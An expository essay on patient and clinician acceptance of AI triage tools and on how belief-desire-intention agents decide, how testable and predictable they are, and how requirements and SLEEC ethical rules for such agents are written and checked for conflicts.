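In an American project from 2020, people's behaviour matched their stated attitudes to robots fairly well. Healthcare in Europe's *Evaluation of contact-free interaction model* reports that about 1,000 survey respondents were open, on average, to robots doing triage and even inserting catheters. The researchers then approached 51 emergency patients in Boston, and 41 agreed to an interview through a tablet on a dog-like robot. But a human clinician conducted the interviews by video call, so the patients' agreement doesn't show that they would accept a robot's own judgement. The interviews also took place in the first spring of the COVID-19 pandemic, when keeping a distance had an obvious appeal.

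Patients in the AMIE study were satisfied, but the satisfaction scores cover only those who agreed to take part. Recruitment was slower than Brodeur and colleagues expected, and halfway through they doubled the payment for a chat from 25 to 50 dollars. People who declined may have disliked the forms and the video call more than the AI, but the scores don't show what they thought.

People who phone a doctor's surgery have not volunteered to test an automated agent. Tech Times UK's *NHS AI Receptionist Can't Understand Yorkshire Accents* (2026) describes EMMA, an automated telephone receptionist that has trouble with local speech in Rotherham. Healthwatch Rotherham, a local patients' organisation, reported frustration and digital exclusion, and some patients went to the surgery in person instead. One of the DAISY practitioners had said in 2022 that strong accents might cause trouble.

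A surgery in North Lincolnshire also uses an AI receptionist called Emma. In Ekko Noticias' *¿Conseguirá Emma, la recepcionista de inteligencia artificial, conquistar a los pacientes*, a report that draws on the BBC, a doctor there says the information he gets from it is good. A patient says she gave up after it failed to understand her date of birth. Both can be right, because the doctor judges the system by the information he receives, and a caller who hangs up may not have given any. The surgery says callers can ask for a person. The two reports establish that calls can fail, but neither counts how many do.

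There is less evidence on what clinicians do. *Emergency department triaging decisions supported by artificial intelligence (AI)* (Xi, 2026) summarises a study by Taylor and colleagues of an AI tool that advised triage nurses. Nurses using the tool were better at identifying patients who needed critical care, and patients moved through the department faster. If those nurses double-checked its advice, as one of the DAISY practitioners planned to do, the checking evidently didn't cancel out these gains. However, this tool differed from DAISY and advised nurses who could see the patient for themselves.

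Average waiting times can hide harm to a minority. English hospitals are introducing check-in tablets that ask emergency patients about their symptoms. According to LBC's *Health bosses introducing 'iPad-style check-ins' for A&E patients*, 18 hospital sites already use the approach and one trial reportedly cut waits by nearly half. Suppose everyone waits four hours before the change. Afterwards, nine patients in ten wait two hours, and the tenth, who struggles with the screen, waits six. The average falls to 2.4 hours, even though the tenth patient waits two hours longer than before. Patient groups quoted by LBC fear this will happen to older and disabled people. RAND Europe's *Using AI to support triage and navigation in the NHS*, which describes an evaluation of AI-supported triage, acknowledges that little is known about what works, for whom and in what context.

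### Medical needs and how to test them

Clinicians and patients both want correct decisions and shorter waits, but they disagree about who should deal with the machine's failures. The DAISY practitioners felt strongly that nurses should not have to troubleshoot the system or help patients use it. Patients who can't work the screen need that help, so a hospital has to provide someone to give it and budget for their time.

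The tests in the table are suggestions. The clinicians' column is based mainly on Townsend and colleagues' interviews. The patients' column combines reports from patients and patient groups with what practitioners believe patients want, and it is less certain.

| Need | Observable test | Clinicians | Patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few missed illnesses | Run the system beside normal triage without affecting care; count misses and false alarms separately for each serious illness | Want trial data before relying on it | Need the same result but have to trust others to check it |
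| Room for human judgement | Use actors who look ill but have normal readings; see whether staff notice and can raise their priority | Want their intuition to count | Want to feel that someone has seen them |
| Useful reasons | Ask a clinician which findings led to a suggestion, and a patient what happens next | Need to choose further tests | Need a plain account of the diagnosis and treatment |
| Time saved | Time the whole process, including double-checking and help with the screen | Less time spent taking histories | A shorter wait, including for those who struggle |
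| Everyone can use it | Recruit people with different accents, languages and disabilities; count abandoned attempts | A complete and accurate history | Not having to repeat themselves or give up |
| A person to turn to | Ask for help at an unexpected moment and time the response | Do not want nurses to become technical support | Want a person quickly |

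## How a belief-desire-intention agent decides, and how predictable that makes it

The Swiss commander who wanted ten practice missions with a drone could read a BDI agent's plans before its first flight. To predict the agent's behavior from those plans, he would also need to know how it uses them, including when it stops following a plan and what it does if a step fails.

De Silva and Mycroft say that agent languages let users understand and predict a system in terms of its beliefs, goals and intentions, without knowing the details of its code. Three short plans are enough to show how far this is true.

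### Three plans for a flood-search drone

Suppose a drone searches a flooded district with these plans:

| Plan | Triggering event | Condition | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Casualty seen | Battery at least 30% and link working | Report the casualty, then hover |
| 2 | Casualty seen | Battery below 30% | Report the casualty, then return to base |
| 3 | Link lost | None | Return to base |

The link is the radio connection to the incident commander. To hover, the agent keeps sending the command "hold position" to the flight controller, the software that runs the rotors. To return, it keeps sending "fly towards base". When the agent sends no commands, the flight controller follows a preset search route.

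### The reasoning cycle, step by step

Bordini, Hübner and colleagues (2020), in *Encapsulating Reactive Behaviour in Goal-based Plans for Programming BDI Agents*, write out the reasoning cycle as a set of algorithms. Winikoff and Cranefield (2014), in *On the Testability of BDI Agent Systems*, give a version that includes recovery from failure. BDI languages differ in the details, but the cycle goes roughly like this:

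1. Perceive. The agent collects statements from its sensors, such as "casualty on the roof of 14 Mill Lane" or "battery at 60%".
2. Update beliefs. It adds statements that are new and deletes beliefs that its sensors no longer support. Each addition or deletion becomes an event, and so does each new goal.
3. Pick an event. The agent deals with one event and leaves the others waiting. A function that the developer can write decides which event goes first.
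4. Find the relevant plans. These are the plans whose trigger matches the event.
5. Find the applicable plans. These are the relevant plans whose condition is true according to the agent's beliefs. If there are none, the event fails.
6. Commit to one. Another function chooses among the applicable plans, and the chosen plan becomes an intention.
7. Execute one step. The agent may have several intentions, so a further function chooses which of them to advance. If the next step is a subgoal instead of an action, it becomes a new event and the agent looks for a plan to achieve it.
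8. Handle failure. If a step fails, the whole plan fails. The agent then looks for another applicable plan for the same event, leaving out those it has already tried. The event fails when no such plan is left.

Suppose the camera software detects a person on a roof when the battery is at 60% and the link is working. The agent adds the belief "casualty seen", which creates an event. Plans 1 and 2 are both relevant, but only Plan 1 is applicable. The agent commits to it, sends the report and starts to hover in the next cycle.

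On another flight the battery is at 22%. The same two plans are relevant, but only Plan 2 is applicable, so the drone reports the casualty and flies home. Anyone who had read the table could have predicted what the drone did on both flights, even without knowing how to program.

The failure step is harder to predict. Suppose the battery is at 22% and the link is working, but the commander's tablet rejects the report. Plan 2 fails at its first step, so the agent never reaches the step that sends the drone home. It looks for another plan, but Plan 1 needs a battery of at least 30%. The event fails, and the flight controller returns to the search route with a low battery. A fire officer could easily have read Plan 2 as "go home, and report the casualty if you can".

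How an agent responds to a failed plan also depends on the programming language. Winikoff and Cranefield explain that many BDI platforms try the remaining plans, as in step 8. Jason instead creates a failure event, for which the programmer can write a separate plan. 2APL lets the programmer write rules that turn a failed plan into a different one. With the same three plans, the drone might therefore fly home in one language and carry on searching in another.

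### Commitment and reconsideration

The agent keeps an intention until the intention finishes, fails or is dropped. In Bordini and colleagues' version, a plan also includes a goal condition, which is true once the agent has achieved the goal. The agent checks these conditions at the start of every cycle and drops any plan whose goal it has achieved, along with everything it was doing as part of that plan.

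An agent may also have to give up a plan that has become impossible. Winikoff and Cranefield quote an early BDI design from 1988 whose designers expected this but left open how the agent would monitor its plans as its beliefs changed.

The basic cycle checks a plan's condition only before the plan starts. If the drone starts hovering with its battery at 60%, it will still be hovering at 29%, and eventually it will come down in the water. Plan 2 won't start, because only a new sighting triggers it. The drone may have a better chance if the casualty moves. If they go behind a chimney and come out again when the battery is at 29%, the agent deletes its belief about the casualty, adds it again and adopts Plan 2, which tells the drone to return.

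A developer could make the agent reconsider all its plans in every cycle, but then the drone might set off for home and turn back several times if the battery reading wavers between 29% and 30%. It is probably better to add a plan for the one change that matters here, such as "if the battery falls below 30% while hovering, stop hovering and return", but somebody has to notice before the flight that this plan is missing.

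### Two flights that the plans do not predict

Suppose the drone is hovering over a casualty with 60% battery when the link drops. The event "link lost" triggers Plan 3, and the agent commits to returning. But its intention to hover is still active, because nothing has ended it. The two intentions now produce conflicting commands, "hold position" and "fly towards base".

The drone's next move depends on the function that chooses which intention to advance. The drone stays where it is if the function always selects the older intention, and flies home if it selects the newer one. If the function alternates between them, the flight controller receives the two commands in turn, and the drone may creep home in short bursts, using up its battery on the way. A commander who has read only the three plans can't predict which of these will happen.

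For the other flight, suppose the link has already dropped and the drone is flying home with 60% battery when it passes over someone on a roof. Neither plan applies, because Plan 1 needs a working link and Plan 2 needs a battery below 30%, so the event fails and the drone flies on. In Bordini and colleagues' version of the cycle, the agent deletes a belief once its sensors no longer support it. The drone could therefore land with no record of the casualty, unless another part of the software kept the video.

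The conditions give four possible cases when the drone sees a casualty:

| | Link working | Link lost |
|---|---|---|
| Battery at least 30% | Plan 1 | No plan applies |
| Battery below 30% | Plan 2 | Plan 2, but the report fails |

The developer can fix both problems. Plan 3 could begin by dropping the intention to hover, and a fourth plan could store the casualty's position and report it when the link comes back or the drone lands. Both changes are easy to write once someone has thought of the situation, and a model checker could search for such situations automatically.

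Four cases are few enough to check by hand, but ten yes-or-no conditions give 2^10 = 1,024 cases. Winikoff and Cranefield discuss a real BDI system for managing business processes at the carmaker Daimler. Its conditions could refer to about 100 variables, which would give about 10^30 combinations even if each variable had only two values. Its developers tested ten scenarios and reported that one of the big challenges was finding conditions that made the system behave correctly in all ten.

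### Counting the possible runs

Winikoff and Cranefield asked whether testing a BDI agent could give enough assurance that it behaves correctly. They measured how hard such testing would be by counting the different runs that the agent's plans allow, because a thorough test would try each at least once.

A belief-desire-intention agent's plans can be represented as a goal-plan tree. The goal at the top branches into the plans that can achieve it, each plan branches into its subgoals, and each subgoal branches into further plans. According to *Observable and Attention-Directing BDI Agents for Human-Autonomy Teaming* (2021), the tree contains every possible way of achieving a task, and a single run of the program follows one path through it.

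Suppose every goal has j applicable plans and every plan has k subgoals, which the agent achieves one after another. Let N(d) be the number of successful runs for a tree with d layers of goals, if nothing goes wrong. The agent needs only one of the j plans, so the possibilities for the plans add up. It needs all k subgoals within that plan, so the possibilities for the subgoals multiply. This gives

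N(d) = j × N(d−1)^k, with N(0) = 1.

With two plans per goal and two subgoals per plan, one layer gives 2 runs. Two layers give 2 × 2² = 8, three give 2 × 8² = 128, and four give 2 × 128² = 32,768.

Failure recovery adds many more possible runs. Without it, a goal with two single-action plans, A and B, has two successful runs, one for each plan. Recovery adds two more, in which one plan fails and the other then succeeds. In a larger tree, this can happen at every goal, and a plan can fail at any of its steps. The table assumes that each plan has one action before, between and after its subgoals.

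| Layers of goals | Successful runs without recovery | Successful runs with recovery |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 8 | 1,024 |
| 3 | 128 | 6,332,669,231,104 |

The tree with three layers has only 42 plans and 62 actions, few enough to read in an afternoon. Trying all its successful runs would take about 200,000 years at one test per second, and in about 18 trillion more runs the agent fails to achieve its goal. An ordinary program with 62 statements and no loops has at most about 7 billion paths, and most such programs have far fewer.

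The extra runs make the agent more likely to achieve its goal. Winikoff and Cranefield calculate this for a tree with three layers, three plans per goal and three subgoals per plan, in which every action has a 5% chance of failing. The agent fails to achieve its main goal 72% of the time without recovery and 0.81% of the time with it. A rescue service would want the agent with recovery, although it is much harder to test.

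But that calculation assumes that actions fail independently and that there is always another plan to try. In a flood, the wind that makes the first plan fail may well make the second fail too. An agent can also easily run out of applicable plans, as the drone example showed. If there is a 5% chance of this each time the agent looks for a plan, the failure rate with recovery rises from 0.81% to 12.8%.

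### What the count leaves out

The count treats every plan in the tree as applicable and lets the agent try them in any order. Real conditions exclude many of these runs. For example, the drone's two casualty plans can never both apply at once, because one needs a battery of at least 30% and the other needs less. If only one plan ever applied to each goal, j would be 1 and there would be one successful run without recovery, however many layers the tree had. Writing conditions that don't overlap could therefore make agents easier to predict, but it leaves the agent fewer alternatives when a plan fails, unless its beliefs have changed in the meantime.

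Real trees are also less regular than the ones in the formula, so Winikoff and Cranefield counted the runs for the Daimler system, whose published diagram has 57 goals. With only one action in each plan at the bottom of the tree, they found 294,912 successful runs without recovery and about a trillion with it. With four actions, the figure with recovery rises to about 3 × 10^20. The large numbers are clearly not just a result of the regular trees, though a single application can't show what is typical.

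A successful run isn't necessarily a correct one. Winikoff and Cranefield give the example of a traffic agent that achieves its goal by turning every light at a junction green. Similarly, a drone could achieve the goal "reach the casualty" by flying through a rescue helicopter's landing area. A tester therefore has to decide whether the behaviour in each run was acceptable, and a count of runs doesn't measure how hard that is.

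The count covers one goal at a time, but a BDI agent can work on several at once. Two intentions with ten steps each can interleave in 184,756 different orders. Many of the differences have no practical effect, such as whether the drone switches on its light just before or just after it sends a report. But in other cases, such as hovering and returning, the order determines where the drone goes. Using several drones adds more possibilities. Two drones with the same three plans might each report the same person and hover over the same roof, and the commander might send two boats.

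The count would leave out both of the drone's surprises, since the conflict involves two intentions and the missed casualty happens because no plan applies. An emergency service would care about both, but not necessarily about the trillions of runs the count includes, which may never matter.

Three years later, in *BDI Agent Testability Revisited*, Winikoff (2017) examined a weaker standard called branch coverage, which requires the tests to take every branch in the program at least once, but not every combination of branches. The tree with 42 plans then needs only 141 tests, which is quite feasible. An ordinary program of the same size needs at most 62, or 122 with a realistic amount of error-handling code. By this measure, BDI agents are still harder to test than ordinary programs, and failure recovery makes little difference.

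Winikoff calls branch coverage a minimum requirement. For the drone, three flights that try each plan once, and a few more that make each step fail, could meet it without ever losing the link during a hover. How an agent responds depends on what it was doing beforehand, which is the main argument for testing whole runs. The tree with 42 plans therefore probably needs well over 141 tests, but testers can learn something useful without running trillions. They could sensibly start with pairs of events that could plausibly happen together, such as a casualty sighting and a lost link.

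### When the right decision comes too late

The reasoning cycle determines the order in which an agent does things but not how long they take. Suppose the camera adds and deletes so many beliefs that 200 events are waiting when the link drops. If the agent handles the oldest event first and each cycle takes 50 milliseconds, it won't get to the lost link for ten seconds. At 15 metres per second, the drone flies another 150 metres along its search route before the agent makes the decision the crew expected.

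Alzetta, Giorgini and colleagues write in *In-time Explainability in Multi-Agent Systems* that most current agent platforms schedule their work on a "best-effort" basis. These platforms ignore deadlines and computing times when deciding what the agent does next, so nobody can guarantee its worst-case performance. Real-time systems offer such guarantees. They distinguish between soft deadlines, where lateness makes the system work less well, and hard deadlines, where lateness counts as a failure. For the insulin pump on a hospital ward, cutting the insulin might have a hard deadline and updating the nurse's display a soft one.

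Alzetta and colleagues propose combining BDI agents with real-time scheduling. One established scheduling method always runs the task with the nearest deadline, and another mechanism reserves processor time for tasks that arrive irregularly, such as handling messages. They prefer to build the agent's reasoning into the real-time system itself. Putting the agent in a separate layer above the real-time software would be easier, but its decisions would then have no guaranteed timing.

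This is difficult because a real-time scheduler requires advance information about what work is coming and how long it will take, but a BDI agent decides what to do as events arrive. Recovering from failed plans makes the problem worse. Suppose the drone must start for home within five seconds of losing the link, and a plan can take two seconds to fail. Two failed attempts can use up four seconds, so a third plan may not finish before the deadline. The agent also needs a way to decide which goals to give up when it can't achieve them all in time. Many agent systems don't address this because their designers assume that every goal will be achieved eventually.

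Alzetta and colleagues are mainly interested in agents that can explain themselves in time for the explanation to be useful. Their paper is a road map and does not test a finished system. It makes a good case that BDI agents need timing guarantees, but it provides no evidence about how much flexibility the agents would keep under those guarantees.

### Putting reactions inside plans

Bordini and colleagues address a different problem: the plans for a single activity are often scattered. In most BDI languages, a reaction such as returning to base when the link is lost is a separate plan with no stated connection to the agent's goal, so only the developer knows how the two are related. Bordini and colleagues give every plan an explicit goal and put the reactions inside the plan.

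For example, the drone's plan for watching a casualty could contain two rules that make the drone stop hovering and return, one for when its battery falls below 30% and one for when its link is lost. The rules would be active only while the drone was watching someone, and a fire officer would find them next to the instruction to hover. They would prevent both the endless hover and the conflicting commands.

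The officer would still need to know how the agent runs the rules. When a rule applies, the agent carries out the rule's steps first and then the plan's remaining steps. A rule containing only "return" would therefore take the drone home and then make it hover over the base. To prevent this, the rule must also end the goal, using a special command in the extended version of Jason.

The agent also applies a change of belief to every intention that contains a matching rule. If two intentions both have a rule for a lost link, it reacts twice. This is harmless if both rules tell the drone to fly home, but less so if both tell it to drop a life raft, because it would drop two.

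Bordini and colleagues tested the idea in two agent languages, Jason and ASTRA, on a task where one agent announces a job and eleven others can bid for it. The extended languages ran faster than the originals, although the researchers say Jason's improvement may be specific to this task. They see the clearer link between goals and reactions as the main benefit. That seems reasonable, but they measured speed, not whether anyone found the plans easier to understand.

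### A predictable choice in an unpredictable place

Given its current beliefs, plans, intentions and waiting events, a BDI agent has only one possible next step, provided the functions that choose among them don't involve chance. A trained neural network that always gives the same output for the same input is just as predictable in this sense. The BDI agent's advantage is that a person can work out many of its choices on paper, while they generally have to run the network to find out what it will do.

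Predicting an agent's behaviour requires knowing more than its choice rule, because its beliefs may be incomplete or wrong, as *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (2013) points out. If a drone's cold battery shows 34% but has only a few minutes of charge left, the crew can correctly predict that the drone will hover and still be wrong about where it will end up.

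The outcome of an agent's decisions also depends on what other agents do. Yadav and Sardina (2012), in *Reasoning about Agent Programs using ATL-like Logics*, propose a logic for reasoning about whether BDI agents can bring about a result whatever the other agents do. The BDI agents must act according to their own plans and goals, while the others may take any physically possible action. In their example, two players compete to collect a piece of gold. One player can guarantee a win if it has plans for moving, picking up the gold and putting it down, but it may lose if it lacks the plans for picking it up.

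Their logic can also be used to compare what an agent could physically achieve with what its plans allow. For example, the drone that ignored the casualty on its way home had a camera and presumably some memory, so it was physically able to record the casualty's position, but it had no plan for doing so. But no additional plan could guarantee that a boat reaches the casualty in time, because this depends on the boat's crew and the water.

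A crew can therefore make conditional predictions with some confidence, such as "if the drone believes the link is down and it is doing nothing else, it will fly home". The second condition is easy to forget, and the conflict between hovering and returning arises because of it. If something goes wrong, a record of the agent's beliefs could help explain its choice.

It is unclear how well people make even these conditional predictions. Winikoff and Cranefield counted runs and Bordini and colleagues timed programs, but neither study gave an agent's plans to the people who would work with it and asked them to predict what it would do next. Watch commanders could try this in a few minutes with the three plans for the drone. The most informative question would be what the drone would do if the link dropped while it was hovering.

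## Writing requirements that end users can read and test

A watch commander may notice that a drone's plans could require it to hover and fly home at the same time. The commander then has to tell the developers what the drone should do instead. A requirement such as "respond sensibly to a lost link" is too vague to test, but the commander can't check one written as program code. Researchers have proposed formats that non-programmers are meant to be able to read and that computers can check.

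### From a user's wish to a test

*User and System Stories* (Rodriguez, Thangarajah and Winikoff, 2021) adapts a format from agile software development, in which a team builds a program in short cycles and shows each version to its users. The paper's example is a group of drones that search for disaster victims.

The developers start with user stories. A user story names a role, what a person in that role wants, and a reason. For example, a drone operator wants to assign areas to the drones so that they find victims and report back. The developers then derive system stories, which have the same three parts but describe what the system has to do. The operator's story leads to system stories about exploring the drone's area, detecting people, and working out where they are. The researchers word these as if the drone were speaking ("I want to detect victims"), which only means that the job belongs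 to the drone's software rather than, say, the control centre's.

Each story also has space for ethical concerns. The story about detecting victims has a note that computer vision may be biased or inaccurate. Another story, in which the system identifies a victim from the drone's images and gives the first responder the victim's medical data, has a note about privacy. A fire service could discuss whether it wants this feature before anyone programs it.

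Stories are too vague to test, so each one gets acceptance criteria. An acceptance criterion is a testable statement of the conditions under which stakeholders accept a behaviour. The "given" part describes the situation, the "when" part describes the trigger, and the "then" part describes the expected result. The drone example includes these four:

| Given | When | Then |
|---|---|---|
| The drone is at base | The operator assigns it an area | It starts exploring |
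| The drone is already exploring | The operator assigns it an area | It adds the area to its queue |
| The area has high priority | The drone receives the area | It searches systematically, in lines |
| The area has low priority | The drone receives the area | It searches by moving at random |

The three parts map onto a BDI plan. "When" gives the plan's triggering event, "given" gives its condition, and the plan's steps should produce the result in "then". The two criteria about priority therefore became two plans for the same goal. Rodriguez and colleagues also keep a ledger that records which story each part of the design and code came from, so a developer who wants to change a plan can find out what it was for.

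The table is easy to read but doesn't cover every case. Suppose a drone is flying home with a low battery when the operator assigns it a high-priority area. Because the drone is neither at base nor exploring, the criteria don't settle whether it should start now or queue the area. Read literally, the criterion for high-priority areas makes it turn round and search on a nearly empty battery. The researchers expected to add conditions such as battery level later, but someone who checked only whether each row made sense could easily approve the table as it stands.

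### Residents in a simulated bushfire

Checking criteria by hand takes a long time if an agent makes thousands of decisions. In *Testing Requirements via User and System Stories in Agent Systems*, Rodriguez, Thangarajah and colleagues (2022) automated the check and tried it on a simulator for planning bushfire evacuations in Australia. The simulator combines models of how a fire spreads, where people live and how traffic moves. An emergency manager decides which zones to warn and when, then sees how well the evacuation works. Emergency services were trialling the simulator at the time.

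The simulated residents are BDI agents. A resident becomes more anxious on seeing smoke or embers or receiving a warning. When anxiety passes a first threshold, the resident makes an initial response, which may include fetching children or other dependents. When it passes a second threshold, the resident starts to leave the area.

The bushfire experts wanted to express things that the earlier format had no words for, so the researchers extended it. A criterion can now mention the agent's type, what it perceives, what it believes, and its current goal or plan. The "then" part can specify that a result must hold immediately, eventually, always or never. One criterion covers residents who have someone to look after. In slightly plainer English, it reads:

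- Given that the agent is a full-time resident,
- and given that it believes it has dependents,
- when its current goal is to make its initial response,
- then eventually it believes that it is on its way to its dependents.

Someone who knows bushfires could probably follow this criterion. But according to its title, the resident's first response is *always* to attend to dependents, while the researchers explain that "eventually" lets the resident finish other activities first. A simulated resident who packs the car for an hour and then fetches the children would therefore pass, which an expert who relied on the title wouldn't expect.

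### Checking the traces

The simulator writes a trace, which is a time-stamped record of what each agent perceived, believed, considered and did. For example, one line records that resident 8344 saw embers at 11:55:30. The next few lines record the resident's new anxiety level and that it has passed both limits. Programmers had already been going through such traces by hand with the experts.

A trace records only changes, so the testing software first works out everything that each agent believed at each step and stores this in a database. It then turns each criterion into a database query. There are four possible results:

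| Result | What the trace contains | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Never triggered | The "when" event does not occur | The tests are too narrow, or the criterion is out of date |
| Condition not met | The event occurs, but the "given" part is false | The condition is too strict, or someone misunderstood the agent's situation |
| Failed | The event occurs and the condition holds, but the expected result does not follow | The program is wrong, or the criterion is |
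| Passed | The expected result follows | The agent did what the criterion requires |

Only "failed" means the agent definitely broke a criterion, so the researchers call it a strong fault and the two results above it weak faults. Weak faults are still worth reporting. If a drone has a criterion for a lost link but every test flight had a good connection, a report that listed only failures would not show that the criterion was never tested. The software can also pick out steps that match no criterion, which may mean a requirement is missing.

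For the evaluation, Rodriguez and colleagues wrote 3 stories containing 9 criteria and checked them against traces of 40 residents from a simulation that the experts had already accepted. The traces had 41,005 lines, which expanded into more than five million stored beliefs. A criterion's conditions held at 220,812 steps, counting a step once for each criterion whose conditions it met. The trigger also occurred at 7,462 of these steps, and the residents then did what the criterion required in all but 6 cases.

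All 6 failures were on the criterion that a resident who passes the second limit should eventually start to evacuate. The simulation ended before these residents could start. When the researchers ran it for longer, everyone left.

This shows a weakness in the word "eventually". A trace that stops can't prove that a resident would never have started to leave, so a failure may only mean that the test was too short. A pass can also mislead, because a resident who starts to leave five hours after passing the limit still meets the criterion, even if the fire arrived after two hours. A deadline would help with both problems. If residents had to start leaving within 30 minutes of passing the limit, a trace covering those 30 minutes would be enough to decide.

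The researchers also altered valid traces to contain 35 known faults, and the software detected all 35. In 16, the expected result did not follow, and in the other 19, the trigger occurred without the right conditions. None of the faults they list tested the word "always". More importantly, the criteria were able to detect every fault chosen, so the result shows that the software checks criteria accurately, but not that the 9 criteria would catch the mistakes programmers ordinarily make. To test this, the researchers suggest making many small changes to the agents' programs and counting how many the criteria detect.

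### From simulated residents to real drones

In a new project, experts would state their expectations first and the developers would build the agent to meet them. The simulator was already several years old, so Rodriguez and colleagues worked with its developer to reconstruct the stories from what it was supposed to do. The experts had already accepted the simulation, so it is unsurprising that it passed nearly every test. The evaluation also included no user study, so it doesn't show whether an emergency manager could write a criterion or understand a failure report. The researchers say such a study would be valuable.

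Each test covers only one agent, so two drones could both pass every test and still hover over the same roof. The "then" part also refers to what the agent believes. That is probably good enough in a simulator, where the program controls the agent's surroundings, but a real drone may believe that it has landed at base when it has landed in the next field. Its test should compare the result with an independent record, such as one from a tracker that the agent's software doesn't control.

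The simulated residents also represent people and do not act in real emergencies. *GT-BDI Model* (Wilmes and Jamshidnejad, 2025) likewise uses BDI agents to represent people trapped in a building. In its simulations, robots shortened the evacuation by an amount that depended on how much the victims trusted the robots. Such models may help a fire service plan, but they are not evidence that the service would accept a BDI agent controlling a robot.

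### Rules with exceptions

A drone can find every victim and still behave unacceptably, for example by filming people without their knowledge. SLEEC rules are meant to prevent such behaviour. Each rule has a trigger, a required response and any exceptions, written in a form that software can check.

Getir Yaman, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *Specification, validation and verification of social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural requirements*, describe the language in detail. They designed it with lawyers, ethicists, sociologists and psychologists, who strongly preferred its wording to the alternatives, mainly because rules with several exceptions were easier to read. "When" introduces the trigger, "then" the response and "unless" an exception. "Within" sets a time limit, and "otherwise" gives a fallback if the agent misses it. One of their rules for a firefighting drone is:

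`when CameraStart then SoundAlarm unless personNearby then GoHome unless temperature > 35`

The drone must sound its alarm when its camera starts. If someone is nearby, it must go home instead, because sounding a loud alarm next to them would be antisocial. Above 35 °C, the drone may film without doing either, because the researchers assume a fire is close by, which matters more than privacy.

The rule uses ordinary words, but it takes some thought to see how they are grouped. Suppose it is 38 °C and nobody is nearby. The last exception could cancel the whole rule or only the instruction to go home, in which case the drone must still sound the alarm. Getir Yaman and colleagues explain that the drone doesn't have to respond above 35 °C, which suggests that the exception cancels the whole rule. Rule writers can use brackets to make the grouping clear, and probably should whenever a rule has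 more than one exception.

A SLEEC rule looks rather like a BDI plan, since both have a trigger, conditions and actions, but the rule is an obligation. An agent with two applicable plans can choose either, whereas it breaks a rule if the trigger occurs, no exception applies and it doesn't respond as required.

### A triage rule and a conflict

Feng, Townsend and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking*, checked 26 SLEEC rules for DAISY, the triage system later tried at Scarborough Hospital. The following rule is invented, but it has the same form:

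`when PatientAsksToStop then not RepeatMeasurement within 30 minutes unless readingCritical`

If a patient asks DAISY to stop, it must take no repeat measurements for 30 minutes unless the patient's last reading was critical. A nurse could read this requirement and object that the exception lets a machine keep measuring someone who has told it to stop. The nurse might prefer DAISY to call a member of staff instead. This would also fit DAISY's purpose better, since according to University of Toronto's *DAISY (The Diagnostic AI System for Robot-Assisted ED Triage)*, it isn't intended for patients who need immediate life-saving treatment.

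Now suppose there is another invented rule:

`when AbnormalReading then RepeatMeasurement within 5 minutes`

This also seems sensible, as a single odd blood pressure reading may be a mistake. At 10:00, a patient has an abnormal reading that isn't critical, so DAISY must repeat the measurement by 10:05. At 10:02, before it has done so, the patient asks to stop. DAISY now must not repeat the measurement until 10:32, so it will break one of the rules whatever it does.

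The conflict arises only if these events happen in this order and close together. If DAISY had repeated the measurement at 10:01, it could have obeyed both rules. Someone reading the rules one at a time could approve both without thinking of this case.

Software can find the conflict, but the hospital has to decide which rule takes priority because the decision involves consent and clinical risk. The hospital could add an exception to the rule about abnormal readings, so that if the patient has asked to stop, DAISY tells a nurse about the reading instead. That seems better to me than measuring the patient anyway.

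Similar conflicts appear in published rule sets. In a health-monitoring example from *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* (2026), the rules conflict when a high-risk user wants privacy, asks to stop the monitoring, and hasn't consented to the system alerting anyone. In an example from *LEGOS-SLEEC* (2025), the smoke alarm goes off while a person is on the floor and hasn't agreed to a call to the emergency services. The people who wrote the rules have to decide when safety outweighs a person's wishes, and better wording wouldn't resolve either case without that decision.

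### What automated checks found

Feng and colleagues translate SLEEC rules into logic and use software to look for sequences of events that obey them. Let R be a set of rules and L(R) the set of sequences that obey every rule in R. The table shows how they define each problem and how many they found in nine rule sets. These sets had 233 rules in total and covered systems such as care robots, autonomous cars and a drone that treats diseased trees.

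| Problem | Definition | All nine sets | DAISY |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rule always conflicts with others | No sequence in L(R) triggers the rule | 0 | 0 |
| A rule sometimes conflicts with others | In some situation that the rules allow, the rule applies but no continuation obeys all of R | 20 | 1 |
| A rule is redundant | L(R) is the same without it | 8 | 1 |
| The rules block something the system is for | No sequence in L(R) contains the desired behaviour | 2 | 0 |
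| The rules allow something harmful | Some sequence in L(R) contains the undesired behaviour | 38 | 5 |

These figures add up to 68 problems, although the paper's abstract gives 62. The stakeholders dismissed another 6 reports of harmful behaviour as false alarms. Checking DAISY's rules took about 30 seconds on a laptop.

Rules that seem sensible separately can together stop a system from doing something it is meant to do. For example, one rule tells a care robot to call for support within 10 minutes if its user falls, and another tells it to leave the user within 15 minutes of calling. The robot therefore has to leave within 25 minutes of the fall, so if the carers want it to stay with the person for at least half an hour, it can't do so without breaking a rule. A reader would have to add the two limits together to notice the conflict.

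*Normative Requirements Operationalization with Large Language Models* (2024) recommends that people first fix rules that always conflict, because these also produce conflicts in particular situations. Redundant rules come last because they do the least harm and fixing a conflict may change which rules are redundant.

Most of the problems that Feng and colleagues found were gaps, which appeared in every rule set. The people who wrote the rules had already met to review them by hand, which probably explains why no rule conflicted every time it applied, as that is the easiest kind of conflict to see. The 20 remaining conflicts each involved two or three rules and depended on particular values of two or three of the 20 to 33 measures. Looking for such combinations by hand would be tedious, and people could easily miss some.

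The team fixed DAISY's seven problems by adding five rules, refining one and merging one. Across all nine sets, 60% of the changes were new rules and only 10% were deletions. So the check mostly helped people say more about what they wanted, rather than tidy up what they had already written. A University of Toronto repository holds the stakeholders' original version of each rule set and the version after checking, in both ordinary English and the formal language, so outsiders can inspect the changes.

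One weakness of the evidence is that the stakeholders, who included an ethicist, a lawyer, a philosopher and a psychologist, were all co-authors of the paper. Feng and colleagues kept them separate from the people who developed the method, but they knew the project well and were commenting on rules they had written themselves. They estimated that the software could have saved them at least 10 hours of meetings, but there was no comparison group working without it to test this. The method also detects only some of the conflicts that arise in particular situations, so there may be conflicts even when it reports none.

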